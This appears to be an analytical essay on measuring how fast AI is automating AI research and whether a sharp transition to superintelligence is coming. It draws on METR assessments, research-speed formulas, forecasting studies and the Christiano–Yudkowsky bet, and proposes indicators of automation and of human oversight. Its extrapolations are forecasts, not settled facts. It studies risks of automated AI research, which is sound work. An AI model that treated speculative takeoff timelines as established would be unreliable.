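Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not speed up, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI would by now have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten, as if each researcher experienced ten days for every calendar day.

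Kwa uses a different formula, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed is labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by compute to the power 0.45. Doubling research speed then takes only 3.5 times the labour. Much of the gap between this and Cotra's tenfold figure arises because Kwa's formula covers only research speed, while Cotra's doubling also has to make up for training compute that grows no faster than before. Cotra notes that tenfold is close to the staff's twelvefold estimate, but such estimates have been unreliable, so this is weak confirmation.

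Both calculations show why a modest overall speed-up can hide a large change in how people work. They also show that a company could automate most of its coding before its overall progress doubled.

### Coding agents and the choice of experiments

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which is a doubling about every 27 days. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it could grow another 100-fold only if it were still at 1% or less. The growth shows how quickly a company can redirect compute to AI workers. But compute is an input to research, and OpenAI could greatly increase the share without a proportionate increase in research output.

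Choosing experiments well is closer to the part of research that people expected to keep. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested this skill in AI models with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran every experiment, so differences in coding skill did not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

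That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, AI matched the best human attempts only about three and a half months before it reached 2.3 times their efficiency. A company that chose all its experiments this well could get the results of 2.3 times as many experiments from the same chips, so compute would limit its research less. But eight tasks are a small sample. Researchers at AI companies also have to decide which problems deserve months of work, and they get feedback on those decisions much more slowly.

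### Under the four readings

The evidence so far counts against a jump between successive systems. Anthropic had unreleased models between its public ones, and dprkay's redrawn graph shows two of them only 1.6 to 1.7 points from public models with the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Even if Mythos was a jump, it amounted to months of progress. This doesn't rule out a larger jump later, but AI is now speeding up research while people still do essential parts of it, so there is at least one stage before full automation.

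Large effects beforehand are also partly visible. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from combining the revenue of two companies. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth did. Anthropic's growth has since slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. These effects are large for an industry but far too small to meet Christiano's test, which requires world output to double.

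*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a plateau in 2027, from people who saw more than any other outsiders. It is little evidence about later years, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

It is much harder to tell how brief the stage will be. That depends mostly on whether the pace of progress is still rising, which two straight lines cannot show because they assume one constant pace before October 2025 and another since. Suppose it would have taken five years at the old pace to get from the AI of October 2026 to some much more capable system. It would take less time at the new pace, and less still if the pace keeps rising.

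| Pace after October 2026 | Time to the more capable system |
|---|---|
| Falls back to the old pace | 60 months |
| Stays at twice the old pace | 30 months |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every year | 17 months |
| Starts at twice the old pace and doubles every four months | 11 months |

Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The assessment is compatible with that, but also with a stage several times as long. The 15% calibration has the same limitation, because a doubled pace shows that AI helps a great deal but not how much more the next model will help.

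Measuring the pace also takes time. METR began its work on 12 August and published on 5 November, and twelve weeks at twice the old pace produce as much progress as nearly six months did before. The judgement that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold became public sixteen weeks after the date it applies to. If the pace doubled every four months from now on, it would rise by a further two-thirds between the first interview and publication of another assessment on the same schedule. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

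## What evidence would confirm or refute a sharp transition

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but this does little to settle the argument about a sharp transition, because both sides expected some acceleration. A better test would be an outcome that only believers in a sharp transition expect. The choice of outcome depends on which reading of "no intermediate stages" the two sides disagree about.

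| Reading | What to measure | What a believer should expect | What a doubter should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump | Progress from one system to the next, including unreleased ones | One step near the human level worth many years at the earlier rate | Steps worth weeks or months, with unreleased systems filling the gaps |
| Brief stages | Time for algorithmic efficiency to double while compute stays flat | Each doubling takes clearly less time than the last | Doublings take as long as before, or longer |
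| Brief stages | Generation time | Rounds shrink from months to weeks or days | Rounds still take several months |
| No early effects | Economic growth while people still do part of the research | World output keeps growing at about 3% a year | Growth stays far above 3% for years |
| No resting level | Share of research that AI does without people, and progress afterwards | The share passes 90% and then 99% without a long pause, and capability keeps rising | The share sticks below 100% for years, or capability levels off once AI does everything |

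The same result can support one reading of a sharp transition and weaken another. For example, long rounds are evidence against brief intermediate stages, but they make a jump past those stages more plausible.

The doubling time of efficiency at constant compute is the hardest of these to observe, because no leading company keeps its compute constant. If efficiency starts to double faster while a company triples its compute for experiments, the extra experiments may explain the entire speedup.

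### Varying labour and compute separately

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. If teams with extra researchers but no extra compute progress much faster, a large AI workforce could speed up research without more chips, and the intermediate stages might be brief. If the extra researchers achieve little, progress after full automation would depend on how quickly the company gets more chips.

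The experiment would need to vary the amount of labour widely. This follows from the earlier formula for a cap on research speed, where *ρ* expresses how well extra labour makes up for a shortage of compute.

| *ρ* | Speed with twice the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 times | 10 times | No cap |
| −0.2 | 1.40 times | 6 times | 32 times |
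| −0.4 | 1.38 times | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 1.33 times | 2 times | 2 times |

With twice the labour, the first two rows differ by about 1%, too little to detect in something as irregular as research progress, even though one row has no cap and the other has a cap of 32 times. The difference is easy to see with a hundred times the labour.

Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour in the experiment as a cheaper substitute for human labour. It may also be the better choice for detecting a cap on the gains from extra labour, because a company can give a team a hundred times as many AI agents but not a hundred times as many people. Their cheapest version is a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers about doubling would provide very little evidence about such a cap.

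A disappointing result with AI labour would be ambiguous, though. A hundred agents might add little because the team lacks compute, or because today's agents all try the same things. Repeating the experiment with each new model would help distinguish these explanations, since better agents should fix the lack of variety but not the lack of compute.

Another useful experiment would test whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make most of their discoveries with little compute. If they often don't, researchers would need experiments near the size of the largest runs. Few organisations have enough compute to carry out this test.

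Researchers could also train models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, to see how much of recent progress came from algorithms and how much from data. If most came from data, an explosion driven by software alone would look less likely, though this depends on the kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering of the text used in pretraining gives a one-time boost, while AI might help produce more of the data used in post-training.

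### Numbers that companies could publish

Some of the missing evidence is probably already in AI companies' accounts. If growth has been steady, the returns to research, *r*, equal the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of effort as an average of the growth in human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by how much a company spends on each. They found no public data on how much companies spend on that inference compute.

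That gap alone can change the answer. Suppose a company spends 20% of its research budget on running AI researchers, and its other two inputs triple every year.

| Yearly growth in compute for AI researchers | *r* if efficiency triples each year | *r* if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 100-fold | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the training compute of models released since 2024, which would narrow the estimate of efficiency growth. They also ask for spending on each research input over time and for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers. The method assumes steady growth, so it would become less reliable during a sharp transition, when it would matter most.

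The share of a company's research budget spent on running AI researchers would be informative by itself. If the company spends efficiently, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index should raise research effort by roughly that share multiplied by *γ*, the percentage increase in copies that would be worth as much as a one-point better model. Older studies imply a *γ* of 15% to 30%. When *r* is 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to rise by about 15% per point, so the company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers with the highest *γ*, and all of it with the lowest. If *r* were 2, these shares would halve. The estimate of *γ* is weak because it combines two studies of different tasks and older models, but a published share of 5% would still be hard to reconcile with an explosion already under way.

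Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far AI has taken over research and how well people can still oversee it. Several of them bear on the table of predictions, though each can also change for other reasons:

| Indicator | Sign that AI is taking over | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI | New company priorities |
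| How a company divides its compute | More for its own AI agents, compared with customers' use | Changes in the market |
| Compute as a share of research spending | A rising share | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
| Number of researchers | A falling number | Less funding |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | A faster fall each year | Algorithms that work better at larger scale |
| What AI may do without human approval | Permission to start large training runs | Rules that staff don't follow in practice |

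The number of researchers could be especially misleading. People may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it needs almost no one. The compute needed to reach a fixed score doesn't measure the best score models can reach. For example, the compute needed to reach 50% on a test could fall every month while no model ever scored above 75%.

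Most of the indicators also measure automation that has already happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that the indicators would hardly move when AI took over the last human task, even if progress then accelerated dramatically.

Outsiders can collect some evidence. In April 2026 METR classified the contributions people and AI agents had made to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends standard indicators across companies, including the share of research engineering tasks that AI agents complete and how much companies use autonomous agents in safety-critical work.

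It is less clear how anyone would use these numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that companies have begun to report some of them but have not proposed thresholds at which they would limit AI's role in research.

### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a disagreement that events would settle before any transition, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's account of the bet, says that he gave an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

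Yudkowsky won. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in July 2025, two days after OpenAI announced its own. Willison's blog post of the same title notes that both systems scored 35 out of 42. They solved the first five problems but failed the sixth, so these results did not contradict Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem.

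Yudkowsky had assigned twice as high a probability as Christiano to an AI winning gold. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view 67% and Christiano's 33%. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have moved only to about 52% for Christiano, because both men had thought that outcome likely.

A commenter on the post thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable than 2, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed that people need not change their minds much. But he had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which would multiply the odds by about 2.3.

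The smaller update seems closer to right on the question of intermediate stages. The medal came sooner than either man thought likely, but AI had reached the level below it first. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard a year earlier with 28 points, one short of gold. Christiano also wrote beforehand that the bet would provide little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems.

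Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet closer to their real disagreement. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a weaker version, giving a chance above 25% that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Four years at 10% would raise output by 46%, less than half of a doubling. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was so close that there was no time for four years of growth. Anyone who bets on a sharp transition has this problem, because the money may be worthless by the time the bet pays out.

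### METR's forecasting study

A forecast about the pace of progress can be tested earlier. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. This meant effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

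METR then asked what they would think if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. Such evidence would remove most of the disagreement, almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' minds. Success on research tasks that take a day would change neither group's forecasts much, because many of them already expected it by 2027. The experts would change their forecasts more if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They thought a tripling would then be more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

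The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Measuring AI research would therefore not settle whether a fast transition would have large effects.

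The last two-year period that counts toward the forecast begins in January 2027. The forecast will come true if progress is then twice as fast as it was between 2018 and 2024 and rises steadily to four times as fast by the end of 2028. METR's estimate for Anthropic makes this look more likely than it did in 2025, although that estimate uses a later baseline and a different measure. METR calls the results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. People may also disagree about whether the forecast came true, since its definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to decide when two very different models are equally valuable.

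Cunningham and colleagues also mention a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. Such a system would confirm the first premise of the argument for a sharp transition, but not the other three.

### What measurements over a limited range can settle

Suppose researchers had perfect data on how fast AI had improved at every level of capability so far. According to Ord, they still could not tell whether growth was singular. If *f*(*A*) is the speed of improvement at capability *A*, the time needed to reach infinity from the present level *A*₀ is

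$$t^{*} = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. But the integral covers every future level of capability, and nobody can measure *f* at levels that AI has not reached.

For example, suppose capability, *A*, starts at 1 and improves at a speed of *A*² per year until it reaches 100. All the data up to that point fit a curve that reaches infinity after one year. But if the speed is 100*A* from then on, growth is only exponential. Now suppose the speed is instead √*A* until *A* reaches 100, and *A*²/1,000 afterwards. The percentage growth rate falls for the first 18 years, but capability reaches infinity ten years later.

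Ord still counts accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion and slowing returns as limited evidence against one. He also suggests looking at how the returns have been changing and at how far and how quickly generation time can fall.

This limit matters less for a sharp transition than for true singular growth. In the first example, capability never becomes infinite, but it rises from 1 to 100 within a year and then doubles about every two and a half days. How long people will have with moderately superhuman AI depends on the next few doublings, and recent measurements are much more relevant to those.

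Even the next few doublings are hard to predict when *r* is close to 1. As shown earlier, AI improves at a similar pace for the first few years whether *r* is just above or just below 1. The difference in pace is much smaller than the disagreement among estimates of a single year's algorithmic progress, so a small error in measuring *r* could reverse the conclusion.

The people with the best data may also have reasons not to share them, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that companies might understate automation if they feared government intervention. They suggest that independent groups check companies' figures, and that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially, perhaps only as industry-wide totals.

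A very brief transition might leave no time to gather this evidence. The case against brief intermediate stages would grow stronger the longer those stages lasted. If AI does all the research at a leading company and is still only moderately superhuman two years later, the stages are not brief. If they are brief, most of the evidence will arrive while they are passing, and a jump past them could be confirmed conclusively only once it had happened.

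*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to require a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A three-month delay would give evaluators that long to study each model before it helped build the next. It would also set a minimum time between model generations, so the evaluators would be measuring a slower process than the one they were worried about.
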